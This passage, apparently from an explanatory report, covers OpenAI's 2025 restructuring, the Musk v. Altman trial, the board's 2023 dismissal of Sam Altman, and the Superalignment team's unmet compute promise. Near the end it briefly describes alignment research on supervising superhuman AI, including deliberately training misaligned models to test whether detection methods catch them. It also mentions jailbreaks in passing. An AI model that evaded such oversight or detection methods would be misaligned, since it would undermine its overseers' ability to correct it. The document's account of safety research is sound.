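The attorneys general of Delaware and California could obstruct this plan, because state attorneys general supervise charities and OpenAI was a Delaware nonprofit with its assets and headquarters in California. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries. OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had begun a review in October 2024, after the first news of a conversion, and later hired a financial adviser to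 examine the terms. The Markup (2025) reported that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, asked OpenAI how it intended to move assets out of the nonprofit.

Opponents made two main objections. The first was that donors had given money to a charity and the charity had produced something extremely valuable, so the public had a claim to that value. The second was that if the nonprofit became a minority shareholder, nobody with a duty to the mission could overrule the company's managers. In April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned Bonta to protect the charity's assets. The company replied in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that the petition "advances serious misconceptions" about OpenAI's charitable focus.

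On 5 May, ten days before it sent that letter, OpenAI had given up the most disputed part of the plan and announced that the nonprofit would keep control, although the company would still abolish the profit caps. Jennings's office attributes the change to "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general. Their influence was probably decisive, because either could have sued OpenAI and delayed the investment.

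The two offices then negotiated for months over what "control" would mean. On 28 October 2025 Jennings said in a statement that she did not object, and Bonta told Fortune (2025) that his office would not oppose the plan in court. OpenAI completed the restructuring that day. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and the business became OpenAI Group PBC.

*Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by Not For Private Gain, a campaign that had opposed the conversion, compares the old structure, the first plan and the result. The table draws on this comparison.

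| | 2019 to 2025 | Plan of December 2024 | Result of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's control | Full control of the company | None beyond a minority shareholder's rights | Appoints the company's directors and must approve safety and security decisions |
| Mission and profit | Mission came first | Directors would balance the two | Mission comes first on safety and security; otherwise directors balance the two |
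| Nonprofit's financial interest | About 2 per cent, plus all profit above the caps | Reportedly worth about $30 billion | 26 per cent, worth about $130 billion, plus a right to more shares later |
| AGI | Reserved for the nonprofit to govern | No provision | No special right |

The campaigners called the result a substantial improvement on the first plan but still contrary to the charitable mission. They particularly regretted the change in the last row. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology previously excluded AGI, so the nonprofit could have decided not to sell AGI, but those rights no longer exclude it.

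The attorneys general saved part of OpenAI's Charter, a statement of principles in which OpenAI had promised that if another project that shared its values came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and help it. Delaware treats the Charter as the principles by which the new company will carry out its mission, while California's agreement only obliges the company to publish it. However, the company's certificate of incorporation does not contain the promise, and Not For Private Gain argues that the promise is therefore not legally binding.

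### Who owns OpenAI and who appoints its directors

When the restructuring closed, the Foundation held 26 per cent of OpenAI Group, Microsoft roughly 27 per cent, and current and former employees and other investors the remaining 47 per cent, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. These are the latest figures given there, and they may have changed since, because issuing new shares to raise money reduces every existing holder's percentage. *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (Daily Journal, May 2026) still put the nonprofit's holding at about a quarter.

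The new arrangement is financially better for the Foundation unless OpenAI makes the enormous profits that the old caps were designed for. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the caps would have let investors and employees take $1 trillion altogether. If OpenAI eventually paid out $500 billion, the Foundation would receive $130 billion from its new 26 per cent share, compared with $10 billion from its old 2 per cent. If OpenAI paid out $10 trillion, the Foundation would receive $2.6 trillion, compared with more than $9 trillion under the caps.

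To make up for some of this, the Foundation has a warrant, a right to receive additional shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after fifteen years. OpenAI has not disclosed how many shares. Not For Private Gain warns that the warrant gives the Foundation a reason to prefer speed when caution would better serve the public. A warrant that pays out only after fifteen years shouldn't affect many individual launch decisions. But the Foundation's 26 per cent stake raises a similar problem, since the Foundation is supposed to restrain the company and now benefits from every rise in its value.

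The Foundation holds the company's Class N shares, which carry the sole right to appoint its directors. Microsoft owns slightly more of the business than the Foundation does but can't appoint directors. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell itself, or create other shares that carry a vote on directors.

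The Foundation can also remove directors. Shareholders can do so by a two-thirds vote, but they can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. Based on the October 2025 holdings, and if every share carries one vote, Microsoft and the holders of about five-sixths of the other investors' and employees' shares could have removed a director against the Foundation's wishes. That would take unusual agreement, and the Foundation would choose the replacement. Still, a director who repeatedly blocked profitable products would have some reason to fear removal.

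A greater weakness is that the two boards consist of almost the same people. At the closing, every Foundation director also sat on the company's board except Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning who chairs the Safety and Security Committee. California gave OpenAI a year to have one more director serve only the Foundation. That deadline passed in October 2026, and OpenAI mentions a second such director in its description of its structure but does not name them. The directors who sit on both boards have to supervise themselves. They owe their first loyalty to the public when they meet as the Foundation, but must also consider shareholders when they meet as the company. The attorneys general responded by requiring annual training on the directors' duties, which seems a weak remedy.

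OpenAI defends the overlap as a way to avoid "fragmented governance". A separate board that met a few times a year might indeed know too little about the company to challenge its managers. But Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence it had ever imposed its values on the business. He overstated this, since the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, although he returned within days.

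### What the Safety and Security Committee may halt

The strongest safeguard in the agreements is that, on safety and security questions, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not the financial interests of shareholders. This is stricter than the usual rule for a public benefit corporation, but it leaves open who decides whether something is a safety question. A launch date, for example, affects both revenue and the time available for testing. Not For Private Gain also criticises the rule for not expressly covering lobbying, where a lab's commercial interests may also conflict with its mission.

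The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation, so the company cannot abolish it. Kolter may attend all of the company's board meetings, without a vote, and receives everything the directors receive. The committee can require the company to reduce a risk through measures "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even if a model has passed the tests in OpenAI's own safety framework. This allows the committee to act on dangers that OpenAI did not foresee when it wrote the framework.

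The conditions set by the two attorneys general don't mention a power to halt training or internal deployment, but the committee may have this power anyway. It oversees safety practices in "model development and deployment", and California required a contract that gives it "an effective approval right" over the company's actions in this area. A broad reading of "development" would include a training run. But the full description of the committee's powers is in a September 2024 board document that OpenAI has not published, so outsiders can't tell how far they extend.

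The attorneys general can enforce all this to some degree. OpenAI has to meet them regularly, and any dispute under the Californian agreement goes to a court in San Francisco. OpenAI must also give California 21 days' notice before the Foundation consents to a change of control or gives up its right to appoint directors. That gives Bonta time to seek a court order, but the agreement does not require his consent.

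### Musk v. Altman

Musk had meanwhile tried to undo the structure in court. He had given OpenAI about $38 million in its early years, and in August 2024 he sued the company, Altman and Brockman in federal court in California. He claimed that they had broken a charitable trust by diverting gifts from their intended public purpose, and had unjustly enriched themselves. He also accused Microsoft of helping them. His lawyer, Steven Molo, accepted that a charity may own a business, but compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop had taken over and sold the Picassos.

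Musk wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman, dismantle the for-profit company and make the defendants hand over up to $150 billion to OpenAI's nonprofit.

OpenAI replied that Musk had himself supported a for-profit arm and had left because the others would not let him control it. Altman and Brockman testified that he had stopped his funding and tried to merge OpenAI into Tesla, his car company. OpenAI's lawyers argued that his gifts had come with no conditions, so there was no trust to enforce, and that he had sued only after founding a competitor, xAI. Musk's side presented a journal from OpenAI's early days in which Brockman had written that it would be "morally bankrupt" to start a for-profit and cut Musk out. Molo also questioned Altman's honesty, using testimony about Altman's dismissal in 2023.

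Musk's motives matter less to the question of whether OpenAI abandoned its mission than either side suggested, because he could have wanted control of the company and still been right that it had. His earlier support for a for-profit arm is more relevant, because it makes it harder to argue that creating one betrayed the founders' agreement. That support does not show whether he would have accepted the company that OpenAI later became.

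On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial, a nine-person advisory jury deliberated for less than two hours and unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the finding and dismissed the case, including the claim against Microsoft.

Musk had three years to sue for breach of a charitable trust. The American Bazaar reports that the cutoff date for that claim was 5 August 2021, exactly three years before he filed, and that the cutoffs for his other two claims were 5 August 2022 and 14 November 2021. OpenAI argued that any harm had happened earlier, since it had openly created its for-profit arm in 2019. Musk answered that the breach was not complete, or that he had not known of it, until Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023. The jurors accepted OpenAI's account.

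That was the first question on the verdict form, and the jury's answer made the rest unnecessary. The jurors did not decide whether Musk's gifts had created a charitable trust or whether Altman and Brockman had broken it. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* notes that they also did not consider OpenAI's argument that Musk had behaved improperly by trying to hire away its staff. William Savitt, who led OpenAI's defence, insisted that the decision was "a substantive one" and that the jury had found Musk's stories to be untrue. The jury did reject Musk's account of when the breach happened or when he knew of it, but Savitt's claim goes well beyond that. Microsoft described the result more accurately when it told Fortune (2026) that it welcomed the dismissal of the claims "as untimely".

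A full verdict would have decided what Musk's donations legally entitled him to, but it would have left open the wider question of whether selling AI to hundreds of millions of people is a good way to make AGI benefit humanity. The attorneys general did not decide that question either. They negotiated conditions for the 2025 transaction and made no finding about whether OpenAI had been faithful to its mission before then.

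Musk called the result a technicality and announced an appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, according to The Decoder (2026). No appeal ruling had appeared by early December 2026. His chances look poor because appeals courts rarely overturn a jury's findings of fact, and Gonzalez Rogers said "a substantial amount of evidence" supported this one.

### The postponed stock-market listing

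The verdict removed an obstacle to selling shares to the public. Three weeks later, on 8 June, OpenAI announced that it had filed confidential paperwork with the US Securities and Exchange Commission for a stock market listing. *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (O'Brien, 2026) put the company's value at $852 billion. OpenAI said it had not chosen a date and that some of its plans were "likely easier as a private company".

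OpenAI's reasons for delaying its IPO have varied. At the end of June, *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (Dina, 2026) reported that Altman was holding out for a valuation of $1 trillion. In September Altman told Fortune's editor that "given everything happening with safety", it would be an "ill-advised moment to go public". *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027* (Garfinkle, 2026) connects the remark to the public alarm after a researcher resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI companies were moving irresponsibly fast. Altman may have been sincere, but a delay was already under discussion for commercial reasons. By 1 December OpenAI was aiming to go public in the first half of 2027 and had lowered its target for a private funding round from $30 billion to at most $20 billion because investors were less interested than it had expected, according to *OpenAI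 Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (EconoTimes, 2026).

A listing would not in itself remove the Foundation's right to appoint directors, since that right is attached to the Class N shares. But once OpenAI's shares traded daily, a decision to hold back a model could cost shareholders billions of dollars within hours. The directors would have to ignore that loss when deciding safety questions, even though most of them would also sit on the board that answers to those shareholders.

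## The removal and return of Sam Altman, November 2023

In November 2023 the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit, which then had full control of the company, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Within five days he had his job back and most of those directors had lost their seats. Outsiders knew about the dispute mainly from leaks, interviews and short official statements until several of the people involved testified about it in the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit.

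On paper, the directors were very powerful. OpenAI (2023) described the nonprofit's board as the governing body for all the organisation's activities. No shareholder could overrule the board, and Microsoft had no seat on it despite investing heavily. The bylaws let a majority remove any director by written consent, without warning or a formal meeting.

The board had nine members at the start of 2023, but three left during the year and nobody replaced them. Three of the remaining six were Altman; Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who chaired the board; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The other three were independent directors who held no shares in the company: Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer website Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, who worked at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. On a board of six,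 four votes were enough to dismiss Altman.

### From dismissal to return

On Thursday 16 November Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner signed a document that dismissed Altman and made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive, according to *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026). They told Altman in a video call on Friday 17 November and announced the decision soon afterwards. They wrote that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no example. They also removed Brockman as chair but expected him to stay on as president. He resigned within hours, as did three researchers. Microsoft had received almost no notice, but it told reporters it remained committed to Murati and her team (O'Brien, 2023).

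On Saturday the staff still did not know what Altman was supposed to have done. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, told them in a memo that the board had not removed Altman for malfeasance. He guessed they were feeling "confusion, sadness, and perhaps some fear" (Fortune, 2023). Investors began pressing for Altman's return, and the directors began discussing it.

Altman and Brockman came to OpenAI's offices to negotiate on Sunday 19 November, with Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, mediating. Murati was already trying to rehire both men. The directors instead replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former chief executive of the video-streaming company Twitch, and said that Altman's lack of transparency had prevented them from supervising the company. At about half past two on Monday morning, Altman texted Murati to ask whether things were going well or badly. "Sam this is very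 bad," she replied. The directors had explained to her why he could not be chief executive, and did not want him to join their meeting.

On Monday 20 November Microsoft announced that it was hiring Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI research group, and offered jobs to OpenAI's other employees. More than 700 of the roughly 770 staff signed a letter threatening to accept Microsoft's offer unless the directors resigned. The signatories included Murati, whose name came first, and Sutskever, who publicly apologised for his part in the dismissal.

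The directors agreed to rehire Altman late on Tuesday 21 November, and he returned as chief executive on the 22nd. Sutskever, McCauley and Toner left the board. D'Angelo stayed and was joined by Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, who became chair, and the economist Lawrence Summers. Altman and Brockman gave up their board seats for the time being, and Altman accepted an investigation into his conduct. At the trial, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo pressed Altman about the terms he had set for his return. California Insider reports that they included removing the old board and giving Nadella a say in approving the new one.

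### What the directors said they had not been told

The directors' oldest complaint concerned the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. Toner testified that she learned of it from screenshots on Twitter (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026). Shivon Zilis, a director until 2023, said that the whole board had expressed "extreme concern" at not being told in advance. Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him, so she was not a neutral witness, but she and Toner agree on this point.

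The lack of notice to the board about ChatGPT probably seemed less important at the time than it does now. OpenAI presented ChatGPT as a research preview, built on a model from a family it already sold to developers, and few people there expected it to become one of the most popular products in the world. Directors do not normally approve every product. Toner's complaint was about a habit of leaving the board uninformed, of which ChatGPT was the most famous example. She said the lack of notice had not surprised her, because she was used to knowing little. It convinced her, she said, that Altman was not interested in helping the board oversee the company.

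Other complaints involved the Deployment Safety Board, a committee that OpenAI and Microsoft had created to review potentially risky models before release. The board of directors, a separate body, relied on Altman to report the committee's decisions. According to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman*, Toner testified that the committee's procedures became "less slapdash" over time but that she still worried about its fragility.

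Microsoft had put a version of GPT-4 into use in India, through its search engine Bing, before the committee had evaluated it. Rosie Campbell, a former member of an OpenAI team that prepared for advanced AI, testified about the incident. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* reports that she did not think this model was very dangerous. She was concerned that, before its models became more powerful, OpenAI needed review procedures that people reliably followed. Microsoft, rather than Altman, had skipped the review. The directors complained that Altman had not told them, and how serious that was depends on when he learned of the test himself.

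According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Altman also told the directors in the winter of 2022 that the committee had approved three somewhat controversial additions to GPT-4, but Toner later found that it had approved only one. This is more damaging than his silence about ChatGPT or India, which may have been an oversight, because he had apparently told the directors that a safety check had taken place when it had not.

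A similar dispute arose over GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI announced eleven days before it dismissed Altman. Toner testified that OpenAI released the model without the committee's review, after Altman had told the directors that it did not need one. Murati said Altman had told her that OpenAI's legal department had exempted a new model from review. Asked under oath whether he had told her the truth, she answered "No". She had asked Jason Kwon, the company's top lawyer, and found that his account did not match Altman's, so to be safe she made sure that the committee reviewed the model, according to *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* (Peters, 2026).

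If Murati was talking about GPT-4 Turbo, she and Toner disagree about whether a review ever took place. Murati is more likely to have known, because she was in charge of the work. By her account, no unreviewed model reached the public, but only because she had checked what Altman told her, which the directors had fewer opportunities to do.

They were also uneasy about Altman's financial interests, and were surprised to learn that he personally owned the $175 million OpenAI Startup Fund. He said he did not benefit from it. Zilis was troubled by a proposed deal to buy energy from Helion, a nuclear fusion company that had not yet shown its technology worked at scale. Altman and Brockman had both invested in Helion, but they had disclosed their interests and did not vote on the deal, which is how a company is supposed to handle such a conflict.

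### Helen Toner's paper

In October 2023 Toner co-published a paper on AI safety. It mentioned criticism of OpenAI over jailbreaks, which are requests phrased to get around a model's safety rules. It also presented Anthropic's approach to safety more favourably than OpenAI's. Altman asked to speak to her about the paper. She testified that he was worried because the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, was investigating OpenAI.

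Altman's objection was reasonable. Regulators might well quote a director's criticism of her own organisation, and many companies would expect a director to warn the chief executive before publishing it. But Toner was an independent director of a charity devoted to safe AI, and it would be odd if joining its board had obliged her to stop assessing AI companies in her research.

The board objected mainly to what Altman did next. In a 2024 interview reported by Fortune (2024), Toner said that he had started lying to other directors to get her off the board. McCauley was more specific at the trial, where she said that Altman had misrepresented her views by telling another director that she wanted Toner to leave. The directors were already discussing whether to dismiss him, so the paper cannot have started the crisis. But it gave them an example they could verify by talking to one another, which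 they could not do with most of what he told them about the company.

### Safety, speed, candour or management

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale in December 2023 to investigate the dismissal. The firm's lawyers interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary that OpenAI published in March 2024, they concluded that the old board had dismissed Altman because of a breakdown in trust, not out of concern about product safety or security, the pace of development, the company's finances, or its statements to investors and customers. They also found that the old board's brief public statement had described its reasons accurately, and that the dismissal was within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

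OpenAI never published the full report (OODA Loop, 2024), so outsiders cannot see which incidents the lawyers examined or how they assessed them. Zilis testified that this troubled her more than anything else in the affair. The directors who commissioned the review also owed their seats to the settlement that brought Altman back, and they had good reason to want the matter closed. Still, the review found that the old board had told the truth about its reasons, which makes it unlikely to have been a simple whitewash.

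The finding about safety is compatible with Toner's testimony that Altman had not given the board "candid and complete information about the safety risks" of OpenAI's products. The directors apparently did not think that GPT-4 Turbo or any other product was too dangerous to sell, but they thought they could not rely on Altman to tell them if one was. In the week of the dismissal, some news reports linked it to a research project called Q*, which had reportedly alarmed some staff, but the law firm's conclusion makes that explanation unlikely.

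Sutskever may have been the director most concerned with safety in the ordinary sense. He had complained that Altman paid too little attention to the risks of AI, according to Fortune (2024). But in his 52-page memo to the board, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports from his testimony that he had been weighing these concerns for about a year. He also had a personal grievance, since Altman had reduced his role in October 2023.

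The evidence about commercial speed comes mostly from Murati. In September 2022, two months before ChatGPT's release, she wrote a document for Altman complaining of "constant panic" and of an approach that amounted to doing everything fast. The company's main goal at the time, she wrote, was $100 million in revenue, and Altman's position was that it did not matter how they got there. Commercial pressure was therefore disrupting the work of the executive who ran research, products and safety, but the document is not evidence that the directors dismissed Altman for moving too fast, and the law firm found that they did not.

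Murati testified that her criticism was "completely management related". She wanted Altman to lead clearly and to stop undermining her. According to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026), she told the court that he would say "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person". She also testified that she had wanted him to remain chief executive. This weakens the popular story that cautious scientists tried to stop a reckless businessman. But her clearest example of his mismanagement was a false statement about a safety review. In a company that builds potentially dangerous systems, a management problem of that kind is also a safety problem, even if the person who reports it objects mainly to how she is managed.

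Altman testified that he "was not trying to deceive the board" and that he felt bad about the misunderstandings. When Molo put it to him that business associates had called him deceptive and a liar, he replied that he had heard people say so. Misunderstanding is a plausible explanation for his failure to report the ChatGPT launch, which he may not have thought important enough to mention. It is harder to accept for the legal clearance that Murati described, or for the views he was said to have attributed to McCauley. If several colleagues independently described the same sort of misunderstanding, that would be strong evidence against his explanation.

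However, the colleagues were not fully independent. Much of the material in Sutskever's memo came from Murati, and Toner testified that the two executives' concerns had substantially strengthened the board's own. Musk's lawyers also chose to present these witnesses to the jury, and Murati now runs a competing company. Their accounts are more credible because some of them predate the lawsuit. Murati wrote down her complaints in 2022, the board cited a lack of candour when it removed Altman in 2023, and Toner described the pattern publicly in May 2024, three months before Musk filed the case he eventually took to trial.

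The best-supported explanation for Altman's removal is therefore that the directors doubted his candour towards them. According to Piedmont Exedra's report on the eighth day of the trial, McCauley grouped the directors' concerns under resistance to oversight, lies, and complaints from senior executives. All three affected the board's ability to do its work, because it met only occasionally and relied on the chief executive for most of its information. The directors could lose confidence in Altman without proving that he had intended to deceive them.

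### Why legal power was not enough

OpenAI's directors had the legal right to choose its chief executive, but they could not make anyone work for that person. The company's value lay mostly in its researchers, who could leave, and in models that ran on Microsoft's computers.

The staff had a large financial interest in Altman's return. Many held shares in the company, and the investment firm Thrive Capital was about to lead a purchase of employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. The sale would have let many employees turn their shares into cash within weeks, but the dismissal put it at risk. Money was probably not their only motive, because many of them admired Altman, and Toner later said that some feared retaliation if they did not support him. McCauley testified that she had heard that Altman and Brockman phoned employees and told them there had been "an evil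 coup". A list of signatures cannot show how much each of these motives mattered.

Microsoft's offer made the threat to leave believable. Hundreds of employees who resign together ordinarily face months of uncertainty and have nowhere to continue their work, but Microsoft could give them salaries, colleagues and the computing power that OpenAI had been renting. Zilis recalled Nadella saying at the time that Microsoft was "below them, above them, around them", which she found terrifying because it implied complete control. Microsoft had this leverage without a vote on the board. If the directors had held out, the same people would probably have gone on building the same kind of models inside Microsoft, where OpenAI's nonprofit would have had no authority. The board could then have lost whatever influence it still had over the technology.

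The board also gave others little reason to take its side. It had a long memo, several specific incidents and the testimony of senior executives, but it published only a single phrase about candour. Employees who had just lost a popular leader could not tell whether he was accused of fraud or of something minor. The directors may have been protecting the executives who had confided in them, and public accusations might have led to a lawsuit. Witnesses at the trial blamed bad legal advice, while experts interviewed in *OpenAI Ouster About Governance, Not Bad Counsel, Pros Say* (Atkins, 2026) thought poor governance was the more likely cause. In either case, the board's silence allowed Altman's supporters to explain the events first.

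According to Toner, Murati told the directors that she would serve as interim chief executive only if they convinced the company that their decision was legitimate. Toner thought Murati could do that herself by telling staff how much her own complaints had contributed to the decision, but said Murati did not realise how much influence she had. Murati, however, recalls pressing the directors for a fuller justification. She thought that they had not followed a trustworthy process and that OpenAI was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart". By Monday morning she was asking Nadella for a public statement of support so that OpenAI would not lose researchers to Google or Musk.

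Both women have a point. As interim chief executive, Murati couldn't defend a decision that the board wouldn't explain, but the board couldn't easily explain it while she, its main source, kept her part in it quiet. The directors should have settled this with her before they signed anything.

### Whether nonprofit control can work

After November 2023 many people concluded that a nonprofit cannot control a company worth tens of billions of dollars. The directors had full legal authority to remove Altman, but he returned within days. The documents that put the mission ahead of investors' returns did not oblige anyone to stay at OpenAI or help the board. The financial pressure also grows with the company's valuation, because staff and investors have more to lose from any decision that puts the mission first.

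The alternative view, which the law firm's findings support, is that this particular board handled the dismissal badly. The directors acted on a shortened timetable, gave important partners no notice, did not carry out a full inquiry and never gave Altman a chance to answer their concerns. They had not secured a successor whom the staff would follow. Shear was their third chief executive in three days, and Murati described him to Altman as a "rando twitch guy". They also did not anticipate that their decision would destabilise the company, even though employees were about to sell shares.

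The directors could reasonably answer that giving notice was also risky. Altman organised his return in less than a week without any preparation. With a month's warning, he could have rallied staff and investors first, or tried to change the board's composition, as Toner believed he was already doing. A proper inquiry would have had to be kept secret from Altman, who controlled most of the information it needed. This is a good argument for acting quickly once the board had decided, but it does not explain why the directors still had no convincing public account of their reasons by the Sunday, when keeping secrets from Altman no longer protected them.

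A better-prepared board would probably have had a real chance of succeeding. Fewer employees might have signed the letter if Murati had publicly supported the decision and the directors had published two or three of their examples and waited until the share sale was complete. Microsoft had at first promised to keep working with Murati, which suggests that it cared more about continuity than about Altman personally. Better preparation would not have ended OpenAI's dependence on Microsoft's computers, however, and the board might still have lost. Because this was a single, badly prepared attempt, it is weak evidence that nonprofit control can never work. It much more strongly supports the narrower conclusion that directors can do little with the right to dismiss a chief executive if they have no allies inside the company and cannot guarantee the staff's pay or the computers they need.

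An ordinary company's board would have faced some of the same difficulties, since star employees can leave any firm. But its directors usually have the support of large shareholders when they remove a chief executive. OpenAI's directors had deliberately made themselves independent of investors, and when they needed help, the investors opposed them. McCauley concluded from this that internal governance was not enough and that governments should regulate advanced AI more strongly. She testified that it was "very suboptimal" for such decisions to depend on one chief executive when the public interest was at stake.

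In March 2024, when OpenAI's new board welcomed Altman back as a director, it announced an anonymous hotline for employees, a stricter conflict-of-interest policy and a committee on the organisation's mission. A hotline might have helped the old directors, who had relied heavily on two executives for their evidence. One of the two had turned against the dismissal almost at once. The board also appointed a former head of the Gates Foundation, a former general counsel of Sony and the chief executive of the delivery company Instacart. These three had much more experience of running large organisations than the directors who had left. Campbell, who still worked at OpenAI then, testified that she was concerned because the new directors lacked their predecessors' experience in safety.

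## OpenAI's safety teams and the promise of computing power

On 5 July 2023, four months before its directors dismissed Altman, OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, led by Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. In an unusually specific promise about resources for safety, OpenAI said that over the next four years it would devote 20 per cent of the compute (computing power) it had "secured to date" to the problem the team would work on.

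OpenAI's Superalignment team wanted to find a way to control AI systems much smarter than people. Labs relied heavily on human judgement to align their models. People compared a model's answers, and training rewarded the kind they preferred. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), this would stop working once people could no longer supervise the systems reliably. The team planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, and to run it on a vast scale. The team also planned to train some models to be misaligned on purpose, to test whether its methods would detect the misalignment. All of this would take a great many chips, so the plan depended on the computing power OpenAI had promised.

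### What a fifth of the compute meant

OpenAI promised 20% of the compute it had secured "to date", meaning by July 2023, however much it bought afterwards. Leike wrote on Twitter that "20% of compute is not a small amount", as AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) reported. Many readers probably took the promise to mean a fifth of everything OpenAI would run. The South China Morning Post left out "to date" and wrote of 20 per cent of the compute that OpenAI "has secured over the next four years".

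Suppose that in July 2023 OpenAI had secured machines that could do 100 units of work a year, and that its total capacity then doubled every year. The team could have received very different amounts of computing power, depending on how OpenAI interpreted its promise.

| Reading of the promise | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Share of the four-year total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's total capacity | 100 | 200 | 400 | 800 | 1,500 units |
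| A fifth of one year's work by the 2023 machines, spread over four years | 5 (5%) | 5 (2.5%) | 5 (1.3%) | 5 (0.6%) | 1.3% |
| A fifth of the 2023 machines, for all four years | 20 (20%) | 20 (10%) | 20 (5%) | 20 (2.5%) | 5.3% |
| A fifth of everything, every year | 20 (20%) | 40 (20%) | 80 (20%) | 160 (20%) | 20% |

The words "to date" rule out the last reading. Under either of the others, OpenAI could keep its promise in full while the team's share of its computing power fell to an eighth of its starting level. A fixed amount is weak evidence of priorities in a company growing this fast, though promising one is not dishonest, since a company cannot easily give away machines it has not yet bought.

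*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites a person familiar with the team's work who said OpenAI never gave the team a clear way to calculate the amount. The team therefore did not know which reading of the promise applied. It could have meant 20 per cent a year, 5 per cent a year, or 1 or 2 per cent for three years and most of the promised compute in the fourth. Under the last reading, nobody could have shown a breach before the summer of 2026.

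Outsiders had even less information, because OpenAI did not say in its announcement how much compute it had secured, set yearly amounts or commit to any public accounting. It also said that "many teams" would contribute to the problem, so it could have counted other groups' compute toward its promise.

### Refused requests and Leike's resignation

Kahn spoke to about six people who knew the team's work. They said the team never received a separate allocation and got far less than 20 per cent through the company's ordinary compute budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter. Between budget meetings, researchers could ask for extra capacity, known as "flex" compute, but managers routinely refused the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, passed on the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions.

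These accounts do not quite prove that OpenAI broke its promise. OpenAI closed the team ten months into the four-year commitment, when an even spread would have given it only about 4 per cent of the July 2023 total, so on some readings a budget far below 20 per cent was to be expected. The refusals are more damaging, because a company that meant to deliver the full amount by 2027 had little reason to keep turning down requests from a team that was so far from reaching it. daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent* summarises a later New Yorker investigation that put the team's share at 1 to 2 per cent of OpenAI's compute. If that is right, OpenAI could have been on course to keep its promise only if it had planned to provide most of the compute in the last year, and it closed the team long before then.

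Five of Kahn's sources said that the compute shortage got worse after the crisis of November 2023. Sutskever had voted to dismiss Altman and never returned to work after Altman was rehired, which left the team without the only person with enough influence to win arguments about compute. Another source said the problems had existed from the beginning. Both accounts can be true if the team was always short of compute and then lost its best advocate in November. But if it was short from the start, resentment over Sutskever's vote cannot be the main cause. Competition from products and other research is a more likely cause. The team still completed some work, including experiments published in December 2023 in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one.

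All of Kahn's sources were anonymous, some because they feared losing their shares under OpenAI's exit agreements, but Leike made a similar complaint under his own name. On 17 May 2024, in the week that Sutskever announced his departure, Leike explained on X why he had resigned. Goldman and Kahn (2024), in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*, reported that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities and that the dispute had reached "a breaking point". He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". According to Wccftech, he also thought that OpenAI was putting too little into security, into making models resistant to deliberate attacks and into the effects of AI on society.

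Like any research leader, Leike had an interest in getting more computing power, but he gave up his position to make the complaint, and several other people described the same refusals. Sutskever was more positive in public and wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build AGI that was "both safe and beneficial".

OpenAI then told the roughly 25 people left on the team that it was disbanding Superalignment and would reassign them within the company. It did not answer Kahn's questions about the computing power. Altman and Brockman thanked Leike and wrote that OpenAI's safety work had to keep pace with the rising stakes of its new models. They wanted to focus more on testing models under development and less on theoretical ways of making future models safe.

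There is a good argument for this, since tests on real models produce evidence, while theoretical work may prepare for systems that turn out quite differently. But OpenAI had founded the team because it expected its existing methods to fail on much more capable systems, and better testing of current models does not remove that concern. In the summer of 2024 Altman restated the promise as at least 20 per cent of computing resources for safety efforts across the whole company. This is much easier to meet, because the original promise was for one research problem, in addition to the safety work OpenAI already did on products such as ChatGPT, while the new version could include all of this work.

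### From three safety teams to one research division

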